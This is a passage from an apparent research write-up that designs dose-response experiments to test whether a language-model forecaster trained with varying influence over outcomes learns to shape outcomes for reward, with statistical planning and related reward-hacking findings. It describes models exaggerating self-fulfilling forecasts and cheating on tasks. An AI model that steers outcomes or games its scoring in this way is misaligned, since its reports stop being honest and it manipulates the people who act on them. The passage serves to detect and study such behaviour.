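The software scores the control's answers as if the control had announced them at leverage λ. Suppose the control announces 30% and the copy trained at λ = 0.3 announces 22.5%. Their scores are 0.21 and 0.20325, where lower is better, so the copy gains 0.00675. The most it could have gained is 0.009, so its captured share is 75%. The share is above half, even though the copy has moved only halfway to the best-scoring answer, because the first half of the move improves the score more than the second.

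Using the control as the baseline cancels errors that both copies make. If the control's answers are 15 percentage points off in either direction, it scores 0.219. A copy with errors of the same size around the best-scoring answer, announcing 0% half the time and 30% the other half, scores 0.210. Its captured share is 100%, even though a perfectly honest copy would also score 0.210. The errors cancel only if the two copies' answers are about equally scattered, so the experimenter should report the scatter.

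Every copy also needs the same sampling settings. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models that could cheat on a number puzzle. One of them cheated 96.3% of the time when it always gave its most likely output and 85.0% when it sampled more freely.

Captured share is plotted against leverage because the incentive changes with the dose. A perfect maximiser has a share of 100% at every dose where there is anything to gain, however sharply its answers change, and an honest forecaster stays at 0%. The next table compares an answerer that always moves halfway to the best-scoring answer with the crude learner described earlier, which slowly picks up a habit from noisy rewards.

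| Leverage λ | Halfway answerer: shift in answer | Halfway answerer: captured share | Crude learner: average shift in answer | Crude learner: captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 points | 75% | 0.04 points | 2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 points | 75% | 0.8 points | 13% |
| 0.3 | 7.5 points | 75% | 14.8 points | 99% |

The halfway answerer's shift grows sixfold, but its captured share stays the same because its behaviour relative to the incentive hasn't changed. The crude learner's share jumps. The scoring formula alone can't cause such a jump, but noise in training can, as it does here.

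Near zero leverage, captured share is almost useless because the gain in its denominator is so small. At λ = 0.1, answering one point too low gives a share of 64%, and answering one point too high gives −96%. At λ = 0.3, the same errors give about 13% and −14%. At λ = 0, the available gain is zero, so the share is undefined. Adding up the gains over all questions before dividing helps, since it keeps questions with tiny denominators from dominating the average. At the lowest leverage levels, it is better to report only the shift in the answer.

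The experimenter should also plot the shift at higher doses, because captured share does not detect overshooting. For example, announcing 0% at λ = 0.3 gives a captured share of zero but moves the event's chance twice as far as the best-scoring answer does.

### When several answers would come true

All of these measures assume a single honest answer to compare with. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three. A newspaper's AI announces the probability $p$ of a run on a bank, readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

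$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct once the newspaper has printed it. A run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast as after the 10% forecast, yet the accuracy gap is zero for all three. An answerer could therefore pass every accuracy test while its choice of forecast greatly affects whether the bank survives.

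Scoring rewards the answerer more for some of these futures than for others. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.09 for announcing either 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that strictly proper scores always favour the outermost self-consistent answers over the ones between them. If the answerer may also exaggerate, a high answer scores better than a low one. Announcing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.054, while the best low answer, about 3%, scores 0.078.

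The answer a model settles on in training doesn't by itself show why it settled there. A model that learns from outcomes as fixed labels will drift to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. A small bonus can help distinguish this from a model that chooses its answer to bring about a rewarded outcome. Suppose the reward includes an extra 0.05 whenever the bank survives, whatever the forecast was. A forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus, so the scoring rule is still strictly proper. With influence, the bonus moves the best answer from 100% to the low end. If copies trained with a bonus for survival settle low, and copies trained from the same starting point with a bonus for a bank run settle high, they are choosing the outcome for the reward.

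The linear mixture avoids this because it has only one self-consistent answer below full leverage. Suppose instead that some share of cases follows the bank-run function and the rest have a fixed 60% chance. There is then only one self-consistent answer until that share reaches about 0.81, when others appear. A perfectly accurate forecaster might start behaving differently at that point.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the real danger is the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers, not its influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, although 80% is precarious. By picking one, the oracle decides something about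 her future that her question left open.

Heitzig's oracle would report a set of probabilities of success. Readers may choose any part of the set and act on it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from their doing so, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists, so the rule fully determines what the oracle reports.

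In the worked example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer. The oracle starts there and calculates that announcing 40% would lead to a chance of about 31%. It adds 31% to the set, calculates the reaction to every combination of the values so far, and repeats. The final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the process never reaches them from 40%. A version that must include every self-consistent answer gives 10% to 90%, which is fairer but not very informative.

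The answer takes a simpler form if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges and two further assumptions hold. First, raising a single-number forecast never lowers the chance of success or makes it jump. Second, announcing a range never provokes a reaction that no single number in it would provoke. The oracle's answer then runs from the chance of success when it gives no answer to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasting would reach from there. With the founder's numbers, that would be 10% to 40%, but the worked example violates the second assumption because ambiguity unsettles the founder.

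Heitzig's proposal also needs good estimates of how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives. Only the announced answer can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem. If training rewarded the oracle for the final result, the oracle could again learn to shape outcomes, by misstating people's reactions so that the rule led to a future that scored better. Heitzig would therefore score the estimates on accuracy alone and let no training signal pass back through the rule.

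In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) handle the same problem by having separate code choose the answer using explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the safer of two self-consistent answers. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can choose one with a gap close to the smallest possible. Nobody appears to have tested either proposal on a trained language model.

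### Training at one leverage and testing at another

Suppose a copy trained at λ = 0.3 answers 15% for the 30% event. It may be responding to its current influence, or it may have learned to exaggerate regardless of how much influence it has. Testing it at a different λ can distinguish these two explanations.

Psychologists have a similar problem with habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard tests. One makes the reward less desirable, and the other reverses the link between response and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. A habit should mostly survive both. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measures the strength of the link as the probability of the outcome after an action minus its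 probability without the action. Leverage is the same kind of quantity, the probability of the event after a forecast of 100% minus its probability after a forecast of 0%.

Applying this to a trained model requires giving each copy some information about its current leverage. If the experimenter silently lowered λ from 0.3 to 0 and left the prompt unchanged, every copy would answer as before, and all of them would look as if they were answering out of habit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states the general principle that an intervention can change an agent's behaviour only through what the agent can do, what it receives or what it believes.

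Telling the AI its new leverage is easy, but its reaction might only reflect sensitivity to wording. A log of past cases is better evidence. Each entry would give a randomly assigned forecast of 0% or 100% and what happened next. For events with a 30% chance, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula implies that about 40 cases give a 50% chance of distinguishing a leverage of 0.3 from zero, and about 80 cases give an 80% chance. All copies of the AI should also see such logs during training to get some practice reading them.

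Each test question needs a fresh context, so the log should not contain the copy's own earlier answers. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten word games in a row, with memory, where they could find the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover this trick, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again.

For the 30% event, the clearest patterns would look like this:

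| Pattern | Trained at 0, tested at 0.3 | Trained at 0.3, tested at 0 | Trained at 0.3, tested at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasting | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Habit | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Learned response to present influence | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Response without training on influence | 15% | 30% | 15% |

A habit of exaggerating is the easiest of these problems to catch, because the copy is also overconfident about events it can't affect, and ordinary accuracy tests would reveal that. A learned response to present influence is more worrying, because such a copy passes every test at zero leverage and exaggerates only when its answers can affect the outcome. If even the control exaggerates when the log shows influence, then the tendency doesn't require a reward for influence and must come from somewhere else, such as pretraining or a general search for high scores.

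A copy trained only at λ = 0.3 may show a habit merely because its training never required it to distinguish one leverage from another. Some copies should therefore train on a mixture of leverages and then be tested on one outside that mixture. A copy that had learned how influence works would answer about 23% at λ = 0.2. At λ = −0.4, where a forecast makes itself less likely to come true, it would answer about 34%, an upward shift that a habit of exaggerating would not produce.

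The length of training may also matter. In the simulations of *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), the longer an agent had trained with reward, the more slowly it stopped responding once its action no longer controlled the reward. An experimenter could check for this by repeating the crossed tests at several points in training. It would be risky to read too much into a negative result, because Molinero and colleagues' reversed-link test failed to detect habits in people at all.

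Honest answers at λ = 0.3 could also mean that the copy can't work out its influence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure to reach a goal may reflect a lack of ability. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that a learner would follow, given enough capacity and experience, from one that it does follow. The experimenter can ask each copy to estimate its influence from the log and to name the answer that would score best. If it can do both and still answers 30%, its honesty is less likely to reflect inability.

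### What the written reasoning can add

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a copy writes that a low forecast will keep depositors calm and so make the forecast come true, that is good evidence that it has connected its answer with the outcome. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives some reason to expect such passages. It reports that patterns models had learned in order to raise their reward also appeared in their reasoning, although most reward models score only the final response.

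The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence. The reward depends only on the number, so training can move a copy from 30% to 15% without the reason appearing in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal representations could contain beliefs that its explanations don't express. Training a small classifier, or probe, to read information directly from the model's internal activity partly addresses this problem. The study of goal-directedness used probes before and after the agent's reasoning. A probe could reveal whether a copy represents its leverage, but not whether it uses that information.

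A model's stated reasons can also have no effect on its answer. A copy might discuss its influence at length and still answer 30%, or add the discussion to a decision it would have made anyway. To test this, the experimenter can delete the passage and let the model continue from there. If the answer goes back to 30%, the passage probably affected it.

After training, the experimenter can ask a more direct question based on Bengio and colleagues' condition for self-consistency, which compares an announced probability with what the model would predict given that announcement. If a copy answers 15%, the experimenter can ask it what the event's chance would be if it announced 15%. A reply of about 25% would mean that the copy can tell its own forecast is wrong. If it replies 15%, it may simply be mistaken. The experimenter should ask this outside training and attach no reward to the reply, so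 that the copy cannot learn which reply is rewarded.

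## Choosing influence levels, training runs and statistical tests

A dose-response curve is informative only if the differences between doses are larger than the random differences between runs at the same dose. The example plan below uses 90 training runs. Nobody has carried it out, and its numbers come from calculation.

### The pilot

The experimenter could start with ten control runs at λ = 0 and ten runs at λ = 0.7, the highest planned dose. The control runs show how much the answers vary between seeds, and the high-dose runs show whether this model learns to shape outcomes at all. If the two groups look alike, there is no dose-response curve to plot yet, and the training may be cancelling the reward for influence.

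The spread between runs determines how many runs the main experiment needs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, uses the standard formula

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs at each of the two doses compared, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With the 5-point spread in Verma's own experiments, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per dose, and detecting 2 points takes 99.

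The spread used in the statistical tests has to come from complete training runs. Asking one trained copy 10,000 questions measures that copy precisely, but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that researchers usually report. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot arms on increasing amounts of data and found a dip at 100 demonstrations, but it used only two seeds at each amount, so the dip could have been noise.

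Very small pilots can also make training look more consistent than it is. On two of the control tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to agree. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. Even with ten, if the pilot gives a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could be anywhere from 3.4 to 9.1. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the experiment might need about half as many runs as planned or more than three times as many.

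Reducing noise often takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a setup with about a third of the spread needed 7 runs instead of 56. In these experiments, the experimenter could reward each answer with its calculated average score, or use the same seeds and question order at every dose and compare matching runs.

### Nine levels, ten runs each

Suppose half the questions have an undisturbed chance of 50%, a quarter have 30% and a quarter have 70%. On the 30% and 70% questions, a shift counts as positive if it moves the answer away from 50%, so a general drift towards low numbers cancels out.

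Under the Brier score, the best answer to a 30% question reaches zero at λ = 0.375, and the best answer to an even question leaves 50% at λ = 0.5. The plan places its levels most closely around these points, where a bend in the incentive could look like a change in the model:

$$\lambda = 0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.35,\ 0.4,\ 0.45,\ 0.55,\ 0.7.$$

It avoids 0.5 itself, because every answer to an even question scores the same there and training has nothing to favour.

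The next table shows how many runs the formula requires at each level and in the control to detect outcome-shaping on the uneven questions, assuming the average shift varies by 5 points between runs. The halfway answerer always moves half as far as a perfect maximiser.

| Leverage λ | Shift of a perfect maximiser | Runs to detect it | Runs to detect a halfway answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 63 | 251 |
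| 0.2 | 6.7 points | 9 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 15 points | under 5 | 7 |
| 0.35 | 23.3 points | under 5 | under 5 |

Ten runs per level are therefore plenty at influence levels of 0.3 and above but far too few at 0.1. Because every other level is compared with the control, splitting the same 90 runs into 26 for the control and 8 for each other level would make each comparison about 10% more precise.

Evenly balanced questions need a different measure, because some copies may go to 0% and others to 100%, which would average out to 50%. Averaging each copy's distance from 50% avoids this. Honest copies will also have an average distance above zero, so the control again provides the baseline. If their answers scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, their average distance is about 4 points.

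### Four candidate curves

Captured share is too unstable at low doses for curve fitting. It is easier to work with the shift itself and write it as

$$\text{shift} = \delta + r(\lambda)\,S(\lambda).$$

Here $S(\lambda)$ is the perfect maximiser's shift, $r$ is the fraction of that shift that the copies make, and δ is any drift that also appears in the control. At every dose, $r$ is 0 for an honest forecaster and 1 for a perfect maximiser. Measuring the shift as a fraction of $S(\lambda)$ removes the bend caused by the scoring rule, so the candidate curves describe only how the response to the incentive changes.

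| Curve | Formula for $r$ | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + c\lambda$, with $a \ge 0$ | Rises by equal steps, or stays constant if $c = 0$ |
| Hill curve | $A\lambda^h/(K^h+\lambda^h)$ | S-shaped if $h$ is above 1, reaching half its maximum $A$ at $\lambda = K$; a larger $h$ makes it steeper |
| Broken line | 0 up to τ, then $s(\lambda-\tau)$ | Flat, then a steady rise |
| Jump | 0 below τ, then $A$ | Flat, then a sudden step |

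A common way to compare such curves is the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = N\ln(\text{RSS}/N) + 2k,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the runs and the curve, and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better, and the second term penalises a curve for its flexibility. When two curves differ by 4.4, the better one has 90% of the weight. The version for small samples adds a slightly larger penalty.

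This comparison can find thresholds that don't exist. Krull (2020), in *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology*, simulated 36,000 experiments on poisoned organisms, half with a true threshold and half without. For steep curves measured at 15 concentrations, the broken-line method selected the threshold in about 93% of the datasets that had one and 92% of those that didn't. This is probably partly because the smooth curve it was compared with had the wrong shape for the data. A threshold can be selected just because the smooth alternative is too inflexible, so the list should include the Hill curve as well as the straight line.

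Krull recommends running simulations of a planned design before collecting data. In this case, a direct calculation already shows what the 90 runs could distinguish, again with a spread of 5 points:

| Two possible truths | Largest difference in shift at a tested level | Could the plan tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Jump near 0.375, or Hill curve with $K = 0.375$ and $h = 20$ | 6.5 points | Yes |
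| Jump near 0.375, or Hill curve with $K = 0.375$ and $h = 50$ | 1.1 points | No |
| Broken line starting at 0.2, or straight line from zero | 4 points | Yes |
| Broken line starting at 0.2, or Hill curve with $h = 3$ | 0.7 points | No |
| Halfway shift at every dose, or the same but honest below 0.25 | 3.3 points | About one time in three |

The Hill curve with $h = 50$ rises mostly between leverages of 0.36 and 0.39, and the plan includes no levels between 0.35 and 0.4. Adding a level in the middle of this gap, then repeating this twice in whichever half contains the rise, would narrow the gap from 0.05 to about 0.006 and take 30 more runs. An even steeper Hill curve would still fit. A Hill curve becomes a perfect step only as $h$ goes to infinity, and *Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses* notes that switches in living cells only approximate one. An experimenter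 who saw such a rise should therefore report the range of leverage in which it took place, without claiming that it was instantaneous.

The fourth comparison matters more for the dispute between the two views. A broken line has a true threshold, below which leverage has no effect, whereas a Hill curve starts to rise as soon as leverage is above zero. The two are so close with $h = 3$, $K = 0.58$ and $A = 1.57$ that separating them would take more than 200 runs at each level. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* reaches a similar conclusion about toxic chemicals, that it is difficult, if not impossible, to identify a threshold with certainty from dose-response data alone.

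### Reporting the onset

Every curve that passes the level fixed in advance has an onset, even a straight line. Toxicologists call the equivalent quantity a benchmark dose. In *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, the European Food Safety Authority prefers the benchmark dose to the older method of reporting the highest dose with no observed effect.

The older method makes a model look safer when the experiment is smaller. With three runs per level, a halfway answerer might not differ significantly from the control until λ = 0.4. With ten runs, the difference would probably become significant at 0.3, and with 36, at 0.2. A benchmark dose becomes more uncertain with less data, but it doesn't systematically rise.

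Suppose the experimenter defines the onset as the influence level at which the shift reaches 10 points. For a halfway answerer, the onset is then λ = 0.33. With ten runs at that level and ten in the control, the 95% interval for the shift is about ±4.7 points, which corresponds to an onset between 0.26 and 0.37. Fitting a curve to all the levels would narrow this range. To get an interval for the fitted onset, the experimenter can repeatedly resample the runs with replacement and refit the curve each time. They should resample whole runs, not single questions, because all of one copy's answers are affected by the same chance variation in its training.

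When the response jumps between two tested levels, the data fit every onset in the gap equally well, so the interval should include at least the whole gap, here 0.35 to 0.4. If no tested level shows a response, researchers can conclude only that the onset lies above 0.7 or doesn't exist.

### Predictions fixed in advance

An experimenter who chooses the curve, the onset level or the training step after seeing the results can usually make a threshold appear or disappear. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, show how to prevent this in a training experiment. They asked whether pricing agents learn to charge more if they keep meeting the same competitor, and registered their hypotheses, statistical test and code before the first of 40 confirmatory runs.

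They also set the smallest effect worth detecting at 0.10 on their profit scale and defined four possible verdicts. An effect would be "substantial" if the test was significant and the whole interval lay above 0.10. It would be a "precise null" if the test was not significant and the interval lay between −0.10 and 0.10, "reversed" if the interval lay below −0.10, and otherwise "inconclusive". The main effect was substantial, at 0.27 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Their test of whether the agents learned to punish price cuts was inconclusive. They acknowledged that they had planned that test with a power of only about one half.

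In the leverage experiment, the registered plan should also fix the training step at which the experimenter tests every copy, the rule for discarding failed runs, and the response each view predicts at each dose. Anything the experimenter thinks of later can still go in the report if it is marked as exploratory.

### Jumps that averaging hides

Suppose every run is either completely honest or a perfect maximiser, and each switches at its own leverage. If these individual onsets follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages look like this:

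| Leverage λ | Runs that have switched | Average shift on uneven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 0.3 | 16% | 2.4 points |
| 0.35 | 31% | 7.2 points |
| 0.4 | 50% | 15 points |
| 0.45 | 69% | 20.7 points |
| 0.55 | 93% | 28 points |

The average rises smoothly although no single model changes gradually. At λ = 0.4, about five of the ten runs would answer 30% to a 30% question and the other five would answer 0%. If every model had changed gradually, all ten would answer about 15%. The average would be about 15% in both cases, but a plot with one dot per run would distinguish them.

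Biologists made this mistake with bacteria. Larger doses of a chemical seemed to make a group of genes, the *lac* operon, more active in each cell. *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* reports that Novick and Weiner found the dose instead changed how many cells had switched the genes on completely.

Toxicologists use the same idea in probit analysis, a common way of fitting death rates to doses. It assumes that each animal has its own tolerance and dies when the dose exceeds it. The smooth curve for the population then describes how tolerances vary. In the experiment on answerers, each run trains at a single influence level, so its result shows only whether its onset lies below that level. The 90 runs in the example would still be enough to estimate the average onset to within about 0.04 and to place the standard deviation of the onsets between roughly 0.06 and 0.14.

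Extrapolating such a curve to low doses is risky. A logistic curve that matches the bell curve at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 stays within about one percentage point of it at every tested level from 0.2 upwards, but at 0.1 it predicts that 0.67% of runs switch, five times as many as the bell curve predicts. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* calculates that an assumed distribution of tolerances can be wrong by several orders of magnitude at very low risks.

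A mixture of switched and unswitched runs could also come from chance, if runs have no fixed tolerance and each has a 50% chance of discovering outcome-shaping at λ = 0.4. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, tested the same two explanations in beetles by giving them the same dose three times, about a month apart. If tolerances differ, the first dose kills the weakest beetles and later doses kill a smaller share of the survivors. If death is random, the share stays about the same. Beetles from meadows followed the first pattern, while those from regularly sprayed fields looked more like the second, perhaps because earlier spraying had already removed the weakest. Fitting formal models to the data didn't show which explanation was right for either group.

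The experimenter could similarly take the five honest runs at λ = 0.4 and train them for the same length of time again. With fixed tolerances, all five should stay honest. If each had a fresh 50% chance of switching, the chance of all five staying honest would be only 3%. Even with a fixed tolerance, a slow learner might switch during the second period, so a result in between would be hard to interpret.

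Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such splits in language models when they varied model size or the mix of training data rather than leverage. For an addition task, they trained 200 small networks at each size. The networks fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the average improved more smoothly. They also retrained a model with half a billion parameters 80 times on each of several data mixtures, after resetting part of it. When 5% of the data were multiple-choice questions, nearly every run failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored about as well as guessing or better.

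In the addition task, the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly, once the network was large enough to learn the method, and most runs at that size still failed. There can therefore be a threshold in what training can produce even if the average across runs rises gradually. To find one in outcome-shaping, the experimenter should report the share of runs that switched at each influence level and how far those runs shifted, as well as the overall average.

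Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from having a single peak. With ten runs, the test is unlikely to detect clusters unless they are far apart. Clustered results also violate the assumption of a bell curve used in the formula for the number of runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that a test's stated error rates can be wrong when results don't follow a bell curve.

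### Jumps that the measure creates

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden improvements in larger language models came from how researchers scored the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they mainly criticized scores such as exact match, which count an answer as either completely right or wrong. These scores can make a steady improvement in the underlying skill look sudden. If a model has to get ten symbols right in a row and its accuracy on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 11% to 60%.

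The same could happen with outcome-shaping. Suppose the experimenter counts a copy as an outcome-shaper if its answers shift by at least 10 points. The halfway answerer shifts by 7.5 points at λ = 0.3 and 11.7 at λ = 0.35, so without noise the proportion of outcome-shapers would jump from 0% to 100% between these levels. With a 5-point cut-off, the same behaviour would produce a jump between λ = 0.2 and 0.3. Since the answers are already probabilities, the experimenter can avoid this by plotting the shift itself.

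Later work found that the choice of measure explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct choice, and the turning points remained. Zhao and colleagues also found their clusters when they measured loss, which is continuous, and in some cases clusters appeared in loss but not in accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the debate and concludes that some abrupt transitions are real features of training.

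In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it assigned to the right number stayed very small for most of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The timing of this rise differed between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

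They traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier text. When they copied 16 of the later version's attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than the shape of a curve because it shows what changed inside the model. An experimenter who found a sudden onset of outcome-shaping could look for a similar internal change between the versions saved before and after it.

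### Too little data at low doses

A curve can look flat at low doses because the effect is absent or because the experiment is too small to detect it. Radiation researchers have argued about this for decades. High doses of radiation cause cancer, and the *linear no-threshold model* assumes the risk is proportional to the dose, so even small doses carry some risk. According to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, some critics believe the model underestimates the risk at low doses, while others believe the body repairs low-dose damage, so there is a threshold or even a benefit.

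It is hard to distinguish between them with data, because so many people develop cancer anyway. *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality* puts the background lifetime risk at about 42% and explains that the number of people a study needs grows with the inverse square of the dose. A study that needed 1,000 people at one dose would need 100,000 at a tenth of it. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* notes that even the very large study of atomic bomb survivors has no statistically significant result below 150 millisieverts. This is a limit of the study and doesn't show that smaller doses are harmless.

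The dispute still affects policy. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the rule that nuclear operators must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. This rule rests on the linear no-threshold model (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

The problem is worse for leverage, because the shift a perfect maximiser would produce shrinks faster than the dose. Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the number of runs needed to detect such a maximiser from 9 to 63. An inverse-square law would give 36. Noisy learning can further reduce outcome-shaping at low doses.

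To support the threshold view, the experimenter would have to show that low-dose copies behave like the control, and a non-significant difference is not enough to show that. Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 3.3 points at λ = 0.2, which is half the ideal shift. With ten runs at each dose, the 95% interval extends about 4.7 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide for a "precise null" even if the two groups gave exactly the same average answer. To have a good chance of finding a precise null, the experimenter would need about 48 runs at λ = 0.2 and 48 in the control, raising the total from 90 to 166.

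Rare switching is just as hard to rule out. If none of ten runs at λ = 0.2 switches to outcome-shaping, the true proportion could still be as high as 26%. If none of 48 runs switches, the upper limit is about 6%.

### Raising the leverage and lowering it again

The separate runs show what a fresh copy learns at each influence level. The experimenter can also train one copy through all the levels from 0 to 0.7 and back down, without resetting it between levels, to find out whether a copy that has learned to shape outcomes will stop when its influence shrinks. Unlike the crossed tests, which change the influence level without further training, this run gives the copy a chance to unlearn the behavior.

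If the copy gives the same answers at each level on the way up and on the way down, training has a single stable result at each level, however steep the curve. If the two paths differ, there may be a range of levels with two stable results, and the copy's history determines which one it reaches. Biologists call the first case *ultrasensitivity* and the second *bistability*, as *Ultrasensitivity and bistability in covalent-modification cycles with positive autoregulation* explains. A bistable system switches on at one threshold and off at a lower one. *Rate and oscillatory switching dynamics of a multilayer visual microcircuit model*, a simulation of brain cells, measures the difference between the two paths by the area between them, and the same measure would work here.

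The scoring rule can produce this by itself at high leverage. For a 30% event, 100% becomes a second stable answer above λ = 0.58. A copy that had settled on 100% at λ = 0.7 would stay there as the leverage fell, then move to 0% once λ dropped below 0.58. Below λ = 0.5, the average Brier score has only one minimum, so if a copy still shaped outcomes after its leverage had returned to zero, the cause would have to be in the model or the training method.

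The AI might be slow to unlearn the exaggeration. Suppose the exaggeration halves every 1,000 training steps once the incentive is gone. If the experimenter holds each level for 500 steps, 71% of the exaggeration remains at the end of the level, and the two paths look quite different. After 4,000 steps, only 6% remains. The experimenter should therefore repeat the sweep with longer stops. A shrinking gap between the paths indicates slow unlearning, while an unchanged gap indicates a second stable state. Individual runs can also help distinguish the two, because slow unlearning appears as a gradual drift in all of them, whereas noise tends to knock copies out of a stable state suddenly and at different times.

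A copy can also get stuck because its answers no longer vary. If it answers 0% every time, all the answers in a group are identical, and the update can't favour a better one. Verma describes the general problem, in which groups with identical rewards produce no learning signal and a stalled training run can look settled. To check for this, the experimenter can make the copy's answers more varied or add a few honest ones to each group. If the copy then returns to answering honestly, it was stuck because it had no better answers to learn from.

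A version that takes less compute tests only one influence level. The experimenter trains two groups of copies at λ = 0.3, one starting from the original model and the other from copies already trained at λ = 0.7. If there is a single stable state, both groups should eventually give the same answers. Hudson's toy forecasters lost much of their steering once training stopped rewarding it, which suggests that the steering was not locked in, but whether the same holds for language models is an open question.

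## What related training experiments found

No published experiment appears to have trained copies of a language model at different levels of leverage. Krueger and colleagues' small learners and the toy forecasters in *Joint Scoring Rules* could influence the outcomes they were scored on, but neither study varied the strength of that influence. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. These experiments varied other factors, such as how many users the model could manipulate, how much cheating it had already seen, or how hard the task was to do honestly.

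### Changing the reward in measured steps

Of the related training experiments, Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules is the closest in design to a leverage experiment. They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with the same questions, optimiser and number of training steps. The model made eight attempts at each question, and only the final probability affected the reward. A leverage experiment could reuse this design, replacing the five rules with five levels of leverage and giving each attempt its own outcome.

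Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted how models would respond when the size of an incentive changed. They studied reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. Reward models tend to give high scores to long answers with headers and lists, so the trained model produces more of these features even when its answers don't improve. Wang and colleagues treated each feature as having a reward value and changed four of these values in eight combinations. They fixed every prediction before doing 54 reinforcement learning runs from six starting models.

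Wang and colleagues' theory applies to training with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For small changes, it implies that a feature shifts in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured across different answers to the same prompt. A feature becomes more common if the answers that have more of it also gain from the change in reward. Wang and colleagues found that they could forecast the model's response this way before training. They also used the covariance over the first 30 training steps to rank the changes by how far the reward would diverge from real quality, and the ranking was nearly right (a rank correlation of 0.94).

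The same theory gives a prediction for leverage. Suppose the control's answers scatter symmetrically around the honest answer $b$ with standard deviation $s$, and each answer has its own outcome. Introducing leverage λ changes the reward for each answer, and the covariance of that change with the answer is

$$-\lambda\,(1-2b)\,s^2.$$

For an event with a 30% chance and a scatter of 10 percentage points, this is −0.0004 at λ = 0.1 and −0.0008 at λ = 0.2. The answers should therefore move down, and at low leverage, doubling the leverage should double the shift. Nobody has tested this prediction, and it becomes inaccurate once the shift is large.

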